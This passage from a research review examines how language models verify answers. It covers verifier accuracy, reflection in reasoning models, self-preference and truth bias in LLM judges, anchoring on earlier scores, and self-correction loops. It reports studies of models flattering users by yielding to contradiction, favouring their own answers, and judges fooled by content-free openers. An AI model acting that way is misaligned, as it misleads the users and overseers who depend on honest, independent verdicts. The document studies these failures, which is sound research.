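GPT-4.1-mini also checked wrong answers from all 15 generators for surface errors (self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers). The better a generator was at solving problems, the fewer of its wrong answers contained such errors.

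Verification therefore helps weaker generators more. On the same 181 problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. The strongest generators gained little because GPT-4o caught few of their errors. With these generators, GPT-4o was also hardly more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

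### Do verifiers re-solve only when something looks wrong?

These results suggest that re-solving the problem leads verifiers to reject answers and that coherence leads them to accept. Zhou and colleagues support each half of this claim separately. They trace many wrongful rejections to the verifier's own faulty solution, and wrongful acceptances to coherent errors. The idea that verifiers switch between two procedures is a further inference.

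The primes example suggests how such a switch might work. Qwen2.5-72B wrote out its own solution only after pointing out the contradiction, so perhaps models check compatibility first and recompute if something looks wrong. But in the coloured-balls example, GPT-4o worked out its own answer even though the candidate was right. To test the idea, researchers would need to count how often verifiers solve the problem before accepting an answer.

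Recomputation could also explain the gap between 68% and 17% if Qwen2.5-72B tends to make the same mistakes as Qwen3-32B, which comes from the same developer. According to Zhou and colleagues, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verification across model families is particularly effective. But shared mistakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. To accept 83% of wrong answers by recomputing, Qwen2.5-72B would have to fail on at least 83% of the problems and reach the candidate's wrong answer each time. Qwen2.5-72B gets about 40% right even on mathematics problems that models solve only 20% to 30% of the time, so the problems in this comparison would have to be much harder still.

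### How solve accuracy relates to verification accuracy

Zhou and colleagues score each verifier by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

The limit on a recomputing verifier's false acceptance rate has a counterpart for balanced accuracy. Let s be the verifier's solve accuracy, and let m be the chance that, when it gets the problem wrong, it makes the same mistake as a wrong candidate. It accepts a share s of right candidates. It rejects a wrong candidate if it solves the problem correctly or makes a different mistake, which happens in a share s + (1 − s)(1 − m) of cases. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

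s + (1 − s)(1 − m)/2.

This ranges from s, if it always repeats the candidate's mistake, to (1 + s)/2, if it never does. The table compares this range with some of Zhou and colleagues' approximate results for mathematics.

| Problems (average solve accuracy of all models) | Verifier | Its solve accuracy | Expected if it recomputes | Actual balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (20–30%) | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 40–70% | 70% |
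| Hard (20–30%) | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 60–80% | 70% |
| Medium (40–50%) | A weaker model | 50% | 50–75% | 70% |
| Medium (40–50%) | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 80–90% | 75% |

Over all problems, better solvers are better verifiers. On hard problems, however, Qwen3-32B solves many more than Qwen2.5-72B but verifies no better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reliable verification requires a level of solving ability that neither model reaches on these problems. Both results are compatible with recomputation, although recomputation could get Qwen2.5-72B to 70% only if the model hardly ever repeated a candidate's mistake.

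On medium problems, verification improves steadily with solve accuracy (the correlation is above 0.9). But Qwen3-32B does worse than it would if it solved each problem without looking at the candidate and then compared the answers. Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B both solve nearly all of the easiest problems, so recomputation would make both nearly perfect verifiers. Yet their balanced accuracies differ by about ten percentage points. Zhou and colleagues think verifiers differ on these problems in how well they detect subtle errors.

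The comparison is rough because it uses averages and some problems contribute more correct candidates than others. Still, it suggests that strong models don't fully use their ability to solve a problem when they verify an answer to it.

On hard problems in ordinary language, verifiers did worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may happen when there are few options and the verifier solves the problem itself, then checks whether the candidate matches its answer. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right candidate and accepts half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. But a compatibility check could also score below 50% if the wrong options sounded more plausible than the right one.

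### Asking for a solution and reasoning for longer

Zhou and colleagues also told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each mathematics problem before evaluating the candidate. The model still caught fewer errors from stronger generators than from weaker ones. The candidate was in the prompt throughout, so it may have influenced the model's own solution. Commit-first judging is meant to avoid this problem.

Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, two reasoning models trained to write long chains of thought. Unlike the other verifiers, they rejected more wrong answers when the problems were easier. We would expect this from verifiers that recompute more often, because a verifier that finds the right answer can reject every wrong one. Like the other verifiers, though, they had more difficulty with errors from strong generators.

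### Do reasoning models correct themselves?

Reasoning models also review their answers without being asked, which researchers call reflection. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reflection changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models (7 to 685 billion parameters) on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each place a solution stated an answer, and human reviewers judged about 94% of these marks correct in a sample of 426.

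More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures don't show that the checks are shallow, because if a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, even a perfect check will usually confirm it. The share of wrong first answers that reflection corrects is more informative, and it can be estimated from Kang and colleagues' accuracy figures. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, DeepSeek-R1-0528 improved from 95.2% to 98.4%, which amounts to correcting two-thirds of its errors. On the much harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, accuracy rose by 0.4 points on each year's set, which amounts to correcting about 3% of the errors.

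Qwen3-8B also corrected two-thirds of its errors on MATH-500, but only 2% on AIME 2024 and 9% on AIME 2025. Reflection therefore seems to catch mistakes only on problems that a model can solve, as we would expect if the model recomputes. But there were few errors on MATH-500, and some may have been tentative guesses rather than answers, or mistakes by the model that did the marking.

The models also reflected most on the problems where they had the least to correct. For example, DeepSeek-R1-0528 stated an answer 6.3 times per solution on MATH-500 and 3.0 times on the harder AIME 2025.

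In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in checks of intermediate steps. They had GPT-5 classify the steps in solutions by four reasoning models, and 85% to 95% of the checks only confirmed the earlier result. Some of these repeated a calculation or tested a result against the conditions of the problem, so a check that confirms an answer isn't necessarily a compatibility check. The researchers then interrupted checks when similar ones had rarely found an error, which shortened the models' output by up to 20.3% and kept accuracy about the same.

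Other evidence suggests that many checks add little. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, another reasoning model, mostly repeat their earlier reasoning after giving a first answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers at this stage, all of them for formatting. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) gave different checkers the same solutions and prompt, and found that models judged their own derivations sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did.

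Examples of successful corrections don't seem to help models learn to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions to about 6,000 problems, varying the share of solutions that changed a wrong answer to a right one from 0% to 100%. The trained models' chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend as that share grew.

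### When a model changes its approach

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for a larger change, in which a model abandons its approach and tries a different one. They found this in about 6.3% of more than a million solutions, mostly by small models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 14% of the time when it changed its approach and 33% when it didn't. Much of this gap arises because the model changes its approach more often on hard problems. When the researchers accounted for differences between problems, it shrank to about eight percentage points. A change of approach may also be a sign that an attempt is already going badly, so this doesn't show that changing does harm.

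The researchers also had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer again with an added instruction to reconsider. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. But about twice as many answers had been wrong as right at the start, so the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled about the same share of its right ones. The instruction also told the model to think step by step, which could improve any attempt. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the model could tell which of its answers were wrong.

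### Is the answer already settled?

If a model's answer is already fixed before it starts checking, the check may have little influence. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with multiple-choice questions. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model answer immediately. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations, and had another model predict it from the text so far.

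On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probes and the forced answers often matched the final answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved gradually as the reasoning went on. The written reasoning therefore seems to matter more when a question takes several steps to answer.

Boppana and colleagues also found that models backtracked almost exclusively in solutions where the probe's prediction changed a lot. Backtracking therefore seems to reflect real uncertainty, although the evidence was inconsistent on whether it happened at the same time as the changes in the probe's prediction. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that a probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to write, which isn't necessarily its final choice.

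An answer that looks settled can still improve. *VERS* (2026) asked a model for its current answer after each paragraph of reasoning and treated the answer as settled when it was the same four times in a row. On 387 questions, returning this answer immediately gave an accuracy of 39.5%, 13.7 percentage points lower than letting the model continue. Ending the reasoning but letting the model write out its answer lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from writing out the answer, and a smaller part from further reflection. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first stated answer, accuracy fell by a similar amount, 3.8 points, and the text was 29.9% shorter.

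### More confidence in wrong answers

Longer reasoning can also make a model more confident in a mistake. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini answer questions at low, medium and high levels of reasoning and state their confidence. On GPQA, more reasoning improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers. When a model lacks the relevant fact, longer reasoning may only produce more text that supports a guess.

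Mei and colleagues then started a new session, showed the model its earlier reasoning and asked it to find flaws. In one case, a model first answered with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961, when the right year was 1969. In the new session, the model identified the reasoning's reliance on biographical guesses and lowered the confidence to 20%. Detecting this weak evidence didn't require the right year. The method made the confidence estimates of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 more accurate, but those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet less accurate.

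Solving the problem again doesn't always help either. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) warns that a verifier that simply writes another fluent solution can replace a right answer with a wrong one. It recommends checks tailored to the candidate, such as looking for arithmetic errors or conditions that the answer violates, and assessing whether the verifier keeps the answer when it finds no problem. But checking the arithmetic wouldn't catch GPT-4o's mistake in the primes problem, where the arithmetic was correct and a verifier would have to notice the missing case.

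## Whether wording, repetition and familiarity sway a model's verdict

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, verifiers missed more errors when stronger models had written the wrong solutions. But strong and weak models' solutions differ in many ways, including wording and length. To test whether one such feature sways a verdict by itself, researchers change that feature and keep the content the same.

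Such experiments can test whether models, like people, favour familiar wording and tend to accept claims by default. Among the foils, Gemma accepted plausible errors more often than absurd ones.

### Repeated statements

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested a version of GPT-3 for the illusory truth effect. They wrote 100 statements, such as "Death Metal is very popular in Finland", and gave the same task to 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen. GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so the second prompt listed its earlier ratings.

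Earlier exposure to a statement of middling credibility raised its truth rating by 0.26 points on a six-point scale in people and by 0.54 in GPT-3. It had no clear effect on the other ratings. The rise disappeared when participants had already rated the statement for truth. GPT-3 may simply have repeated the earlier rating, which was in its prompt.

The other ratings matter because people also come to like things they see often, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If repetition raises every rating, the model isn't treating familiarity specifically as a sign of truth. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák tested this on four newer models in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026). They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point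 scale. The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Only Gemma's ratings clearly resembled people's. Repetition raised Qwen's importance ratings more than its truth ratings, and had no detectable effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. The effect in GPT-3 therefore does not hold for language models in general.

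The design may also overstate the effect in Gemma and Qwen. A model playing a social media user may imitate how such users behave, and a repeated post could be a sign that many people believe it. The ratings also depended heavily on context. Differences between simulation runs, each with its own mix of other posts, accounted for about a quarter of the variation, as much as differences between the statements. All four models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

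### Perplexity as a counterpart of fluency

The usual measure of how predictable a text is to a model is perplexity. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N).

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives two of them a probability of 1/2 and the other two a probability of 1/8. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is the nearest counterpart of fluency because it depends on both the text and the reader. The same sentence can be more predictable to one model than to another, and a model's own writing is usually more predictable to it than other models' writing.

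This could explain self-preference, the tendency of LLM judges to favour their own answers. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference went together with an ability to recognise them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same message. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

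Wataoka and colleagues then compared six open models' preferences with perplexity. Four favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did, and to about the same extent whether or not one of the replies was their own. The researchers concluded that judges favour their own answers because those answers are familiar.

This argument has gaps. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models they tested. Low perplexity also doesn't always lead to self-preference, since one of the four models that favoured predictable text, a 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model, underrated its own replies.

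Later studies found that perplexity explains only part of what judges prefer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter judge pairs of answers in different languages. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which explains 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also tended to prefer English answers over Chinese ones of equal perplexity. Token probabilities also failed to predict which of Gemma's own wrong answers it would reject.

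*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had judges evaluate selections that they and other models had made, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference was no longer significant after the study accounted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. But telling a judge which model had made a selection still changed the score it gave, and familiarity can't explain that because the selection stayed the same.

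### Are the judge's own answers simply better?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes two 2025 studies that raised this objection, each led by a researcher named Chen. One used tasks with verifiable answers to separate deserved preference from harmful preference, and the other showed that simply comparing scores can mix bias with quality.

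A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a right one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right, since it has already failed on that question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, its original votes were mistakes rather than favouritism.

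They repeated four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Panickssery and both Chen groups, with 37,448 comparisons. Only about 10% of the self-preference remained. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B had got wrong, for example, it gave its own wrong answer an average 31% probability of being the better one, but gave other models' wrong answers about 36%. In the news-summary experiments, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries more than its own.

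The remaining effect was larger in some of the stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MATH-500 a probability of 54%, compared with about 34% for the substitutes, though this result is based on only 20 errors. Asking judges to reason step by step did not reliably reduce the effect and seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judge models on objective criteria, such as whether a text obeyed an instruction like "no commas" or whether a program would pass a particular test. They divided each judge's false acceptance rate on its own output by its rate on output from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

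For instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The effect was much larger for programs. The ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, although 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall. A model that misunderstands a programming problem may make the same mistake when writing its program and when judging it. These ratios could therefore come from repeated reasoning errors as well as from familiar wording.

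### Self-preference in recent judges

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven.

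Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about the same (1.26 places) when the judges received no grading criteria. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions, so they evidently don't need to be told which answers are their own to favour them.

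A judge's bias toward its own answers can show up in its rankings but not in its scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower than they did on a five-point scale.

Because all the judges ranked the same answers, a model couldn't appear biased just by writing good ones. But the comparison doesn't show which judge was right, and the researchers had not finished checking the rankings with doctors. A model that favors a treatment will recommend it and give high rankings to other answers that recommend it. So self-preference persists in recent models, but it may come from shared beliefs and standards as well as familiar wording.

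### Length, empty openers and authority

These judges ranked longer answers higher in Ansari and colleagues' experiment. Doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places, even after the researchers accounted for who wrote it. Longer medical answers may contain more useful information, so this alone doesn't show that judges reward length. But Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions. Those scores can't have come from how well the answers fitted the questions, let alone from recomputation.

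*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a more extreme failure, in which openers with no content fool judges. These openers contain no answer to compare, so the judge may be treating them as a sign that a careful solution follows.

The source of an answer or its place in the prompt can also sway a model's verdict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, cite an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement fell from 95% to 15% when the same text was attributed to a different source. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models defer more to authorities than to users' opinions, and more on subjective questions than on objective ones. Reasoning reduced this deference, but models rarely wrote in their reasoning that they had moved away from the suggested answer.

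The order of the options can also affect a model's verdict. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between two texts, showing each pair in both orders. The order determined the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. Order doesn't explain the self-preference that Ansari and colleagues found, because they shuffled the answers and corrected for position.

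### Irrelevant earlier scores

Some systems have a judge score an answer, then ask for a revision and have a judge score that too. The earlier score may still be in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether it influences the new one, using 20 fixed texts and eight models. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. Another added a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers chose this score at random from below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

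Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's scores barely changed. For GPT-4.1, the presence of the note had a much larger effect than the score it contained. The average effect was much smaller for code reviews than for summaries, creative writing or factual answers.

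Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real classification data labeled by people. The note prevented 48% of the corrections the judge would otherwise have made, and changed about 10% of the judge's correct verdicts to the wrong label the note suggested. In the scoring experiment, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the effect, but the warning helped somewhat with the classification data.

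Using an earlier score isn't necessarily irrational, since the judge could not detect that the score was random and a real one would usually be informative. But a judge that uses one isn't checking the text independently. The experiment also shows that cues can make judges more likely to reject a text, not only to accept it.

### Spotting fake reviews

Lie-detection tasks can show whether models accept claims by default. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, people judged 59% to 64% of messages true, while early chatbots judged 67% to 99% true. Later studies report accuracy separately for true and false items.

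*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) and *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) both tested models on 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half made up. Both compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same companies. The table shows Jittham's results, with d′ (sensitivity) calculated from the two acceptance rates.

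| Model | Type | Genuine reviews accepted | Fake reviews accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 98% | 86% | 0.97 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 74% | 27% | 1.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ordinary | 73% | 55% | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 41% | 20% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 53% | 50% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 80% | 56% | 0.69 |

Three of the six models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1) showed a truth bias, wrongly accepting many more reviews than they wrongly rejected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite, and the other two made both errors about equally often.

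In each pair, the reasoning model was better at telling genuine reviews from fake ones, although with only 100 reviews of each kind, some of these differences could be due to chance. Reasoning had no consistent effect on how many reviews the models accepted. The OpenAI and Anthropic reasoning models accepted fewer than their non-reasoning counterparts, but DeepSeek-R1 accepted more than DeepSeek-V3. Barkett and colleagues found the same reversal. With a neutral prompt, R1 called 92.5% of the reviews truthful, compared with 60% for V3.

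Barkett and colleagues also tried a prompt that said the text might be deceptive. This made Claude 3.5 Haiku more suspicious but lowered its overall accuracy from 62.5% to 58.5%. The same warning raised o3's accuracy from 67% to 74.5%. Warnings had mostly made people more cautious, so Haiku's result is closer to theirs.

Jittham then contradicted each of the models' verdicts, whether it was "truthful" or "deceptive". The first verdicts from o3 were evenly split, but after being contradicted it became more inclined to call reviews truthful, and its detection of fakes fell from 73% to 55%. If it had simply given in to the user, it should have switched about equally often in both directions. The size of the shift towards "truthful" is uncertain because Jittham's figures for how often the models switched don't match the reported loss of accuracy.

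A model cannot check a hotel review by recomputation, so these experiments only test what models do when they have to rely on cues and expectations. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined the reasons a Mistral model gave for its verdicts. When it accepted a deceptive text, the reasons often included an honest tone, emotion or coherence. When it rejected a truthful one, the most common reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science. This fits the prediction that a verifier relying on plausibility will also reject surprising truths, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

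These experiments show that reasoning doesn't automatically remove a truth bias, but the models tested are now old, so we can't infer from the results how strong the bias is in the best current models.

### Questions with false premises

Models can also accept a false claim that is part of a question. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested models with questions like the one about Moses, such as which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid. The church is in Barcelona, so the tempting answer, "Antoni Gaudí", accepts a false location. A version of GPT-3 gave this kind of answer 72% of the time.

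A newer model can fail in a similar way when the false premise is harder to see. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tested models on self-contradictory math problems. A simple example would be that Ben has 5 pens, Ann has twice as many as Ben, and Ann has 12. A model that adds 5 and 12 and answers "17" has accepted premises that can't all be true.

GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, went along with 36% of the contradictory problems, and with 70% when the researchers left out problems that were too hard for the model. A lack of ability alone therefore can't explain the failure. As with the Moses question, a model can work on the answer without checking the premise.

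The study found that training on human feedback increased the effect, so part of the cause may be a learned tendency to agree. If so, a model might detect the contradiction and still answer, so we can't tell from the reply alone whether the check failed or the model did not use the result.

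## How models check their own work

A model that answers a question containing a false premise may still be able to spot the problem if asked to check. Many systems therefore make checking a separate step. In a self-critique loop, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and uses the criticism to write a new one. The loop repeats until the model accepts an answer or reaches the maximum number of rounds.

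The loop helps only if it repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Suppose a share p of the first answers are right, and the model's correct and false acceptance rates are c and f. Let r be the chance that a revision turns a rejected wrong answer into a right one, and b the chance that it turns a rejected right answer into a wrong one. One round then changes accuracy by

(1 − p)(1 − f)r − p(1 − c)b.

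Suppose a model checks 100 answers, 80 of them right, and revises the ones it rejects. If it accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, it rejects 8 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If 30% of the revisions to wrong answers succeed and half of the revisions to right answers introduce errors, the model fixes 3 answers and spoils 4. Accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, even though the model is clearly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

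### Early results

In 2023, papers such as Self-Refine reported that models could improve their answers by criticising them. Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this on school mathematics, common-sense questions and questions that combine several facts. Without outside feedback, models struggled to judge their own reasoning, and revising it often made their answers worse. Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models were poor at finding errors in their reasoning but could fix them when told where they were. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues consider this ability to fix errors unsurprising, because continuing from a correct step takes the same abilities as solving the problem from the start.

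Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared self-critique with a sound external verifier, a program that checks answers reliably. They gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds. The model had to combine four numbers to make 24 (Game of 24), colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour (graph colouring), and plan how to rearrange blocks (Blocksworld). The fourth kind, Mystery Blocksworld, is Blocksworld in disguised wording.

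The table shows the share of problems solved with one answer, with up to 15 rounds of self-critique, and with the external verifier. In one version, the verifier's only feedback was that GPT-4's last answer was wrong. In another, GPT-4 got no feedback and made fresh attempts, up to 15, until the verifier accepted one. The last two columns give GPT-4's acceptance rates when it acted as the verifier in a separate test.

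| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Verifier reports "wrong" | Fresh attempts | Right answers GPT-4 accepts | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 3% | 0.5% |

Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost everything, including its own correct answers, which is the opposite of a truth bias. When critiquing colourings, GPT-4 cited connections that didn't exist and got colours wrong, even though a colouring should be easy to check by comparing the colours at the two ends of each connection.

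GPT-4 also rejected some valid expressions after evaluating them correctly. When it had to evaluate expressions that equal 24 before judging them, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%.

A reliable verdict mattered much more than the content of the feedback. Listing every error helped in Blocksworld (83%, compared with 60% when GPT-4 was told only that its answer was wrong) but not in the other tasks where Stechly and colleagues tried it. Fresh attempts with no feedback gave similar gains. GPT-4 has long been out of date, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

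### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave an error in its own answer because it can't correct the error or because it never starts to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which the model wrote a new reply. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message doesn't lack the knowledge to correct it.

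Tsui tested 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length. The errors came from three sets:

- 286 trivial tasks with a simple mistake, such as a number that is off by one
- 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems, in which GPT-4.1 had inserted a reasoning error
- 448 mathematics solutions with errors that language models had really made

Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message),

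where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. If a model succeeds in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 20% when it is its own, the blind spot is 75%.

The average blind spot was 64.5%. Tsui found a similar average (62.8%) on tasks such as logical deduction and tracking objects. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had little or none, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies.

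Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also reduced it, but by less. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it. Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode off, went from 4.5% to 79%.

### Why the check might not start

The word "Wait" contains no information about the error, so a model that corrects the error after reading "Wait" must already have been able to do so. Tsui concludes that models have this ability but nothing activates it, and suggests that training data is the cause. In five common collections of example replies, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections of text by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

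To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model also improved on the mathematics problems, even though more than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics. It can't have learned much about typical mathematical errors from those traces, so it more likely acquired a general tendency to reconsider.

Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui compared the models' internal values at the last token of each error when the error was in the model's reply and when it was in the user's message, then averaged the differences. Shifting the values at layer 13 towards the "user's message" state made the models correct more of their own errors, while a random shift of the same size generally had little effect. But "Wait" hardly moved the values in this direction, so it must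 work mostly in some other way.

### Do these results apply to natural errors?

The two conditions differ in where the error appears in the conversation as well as in whose error it is. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and may reach the right answer by solving the problem, without judging the wrong answer. When the error is in the model's own reply, the question already has an answer and the natural next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation. When the model leaves its own error uncorrected, it may therefore be failing to start a new solution rather than a check.

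Every case in the three sets also contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told a small model to reconsider, it changed about the same share of its answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

The inserted errors are also unlike most errors a model makes on its own. A model that knows 1 + 1 is 2 would rarely write 3. Tsui therefore took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of these corrections could be lucky, since a model that solves a problem only some of the time may succeed on a second attempt without noticing the error.

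Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound, because a model might miss an error in both conditions despite having the knowledge to catch it. Still, the blind spot alone accounts for few natural errors. For the rest, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may check the answer and find that it fits. The reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied started checks, but these rarely changed the answer.

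### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

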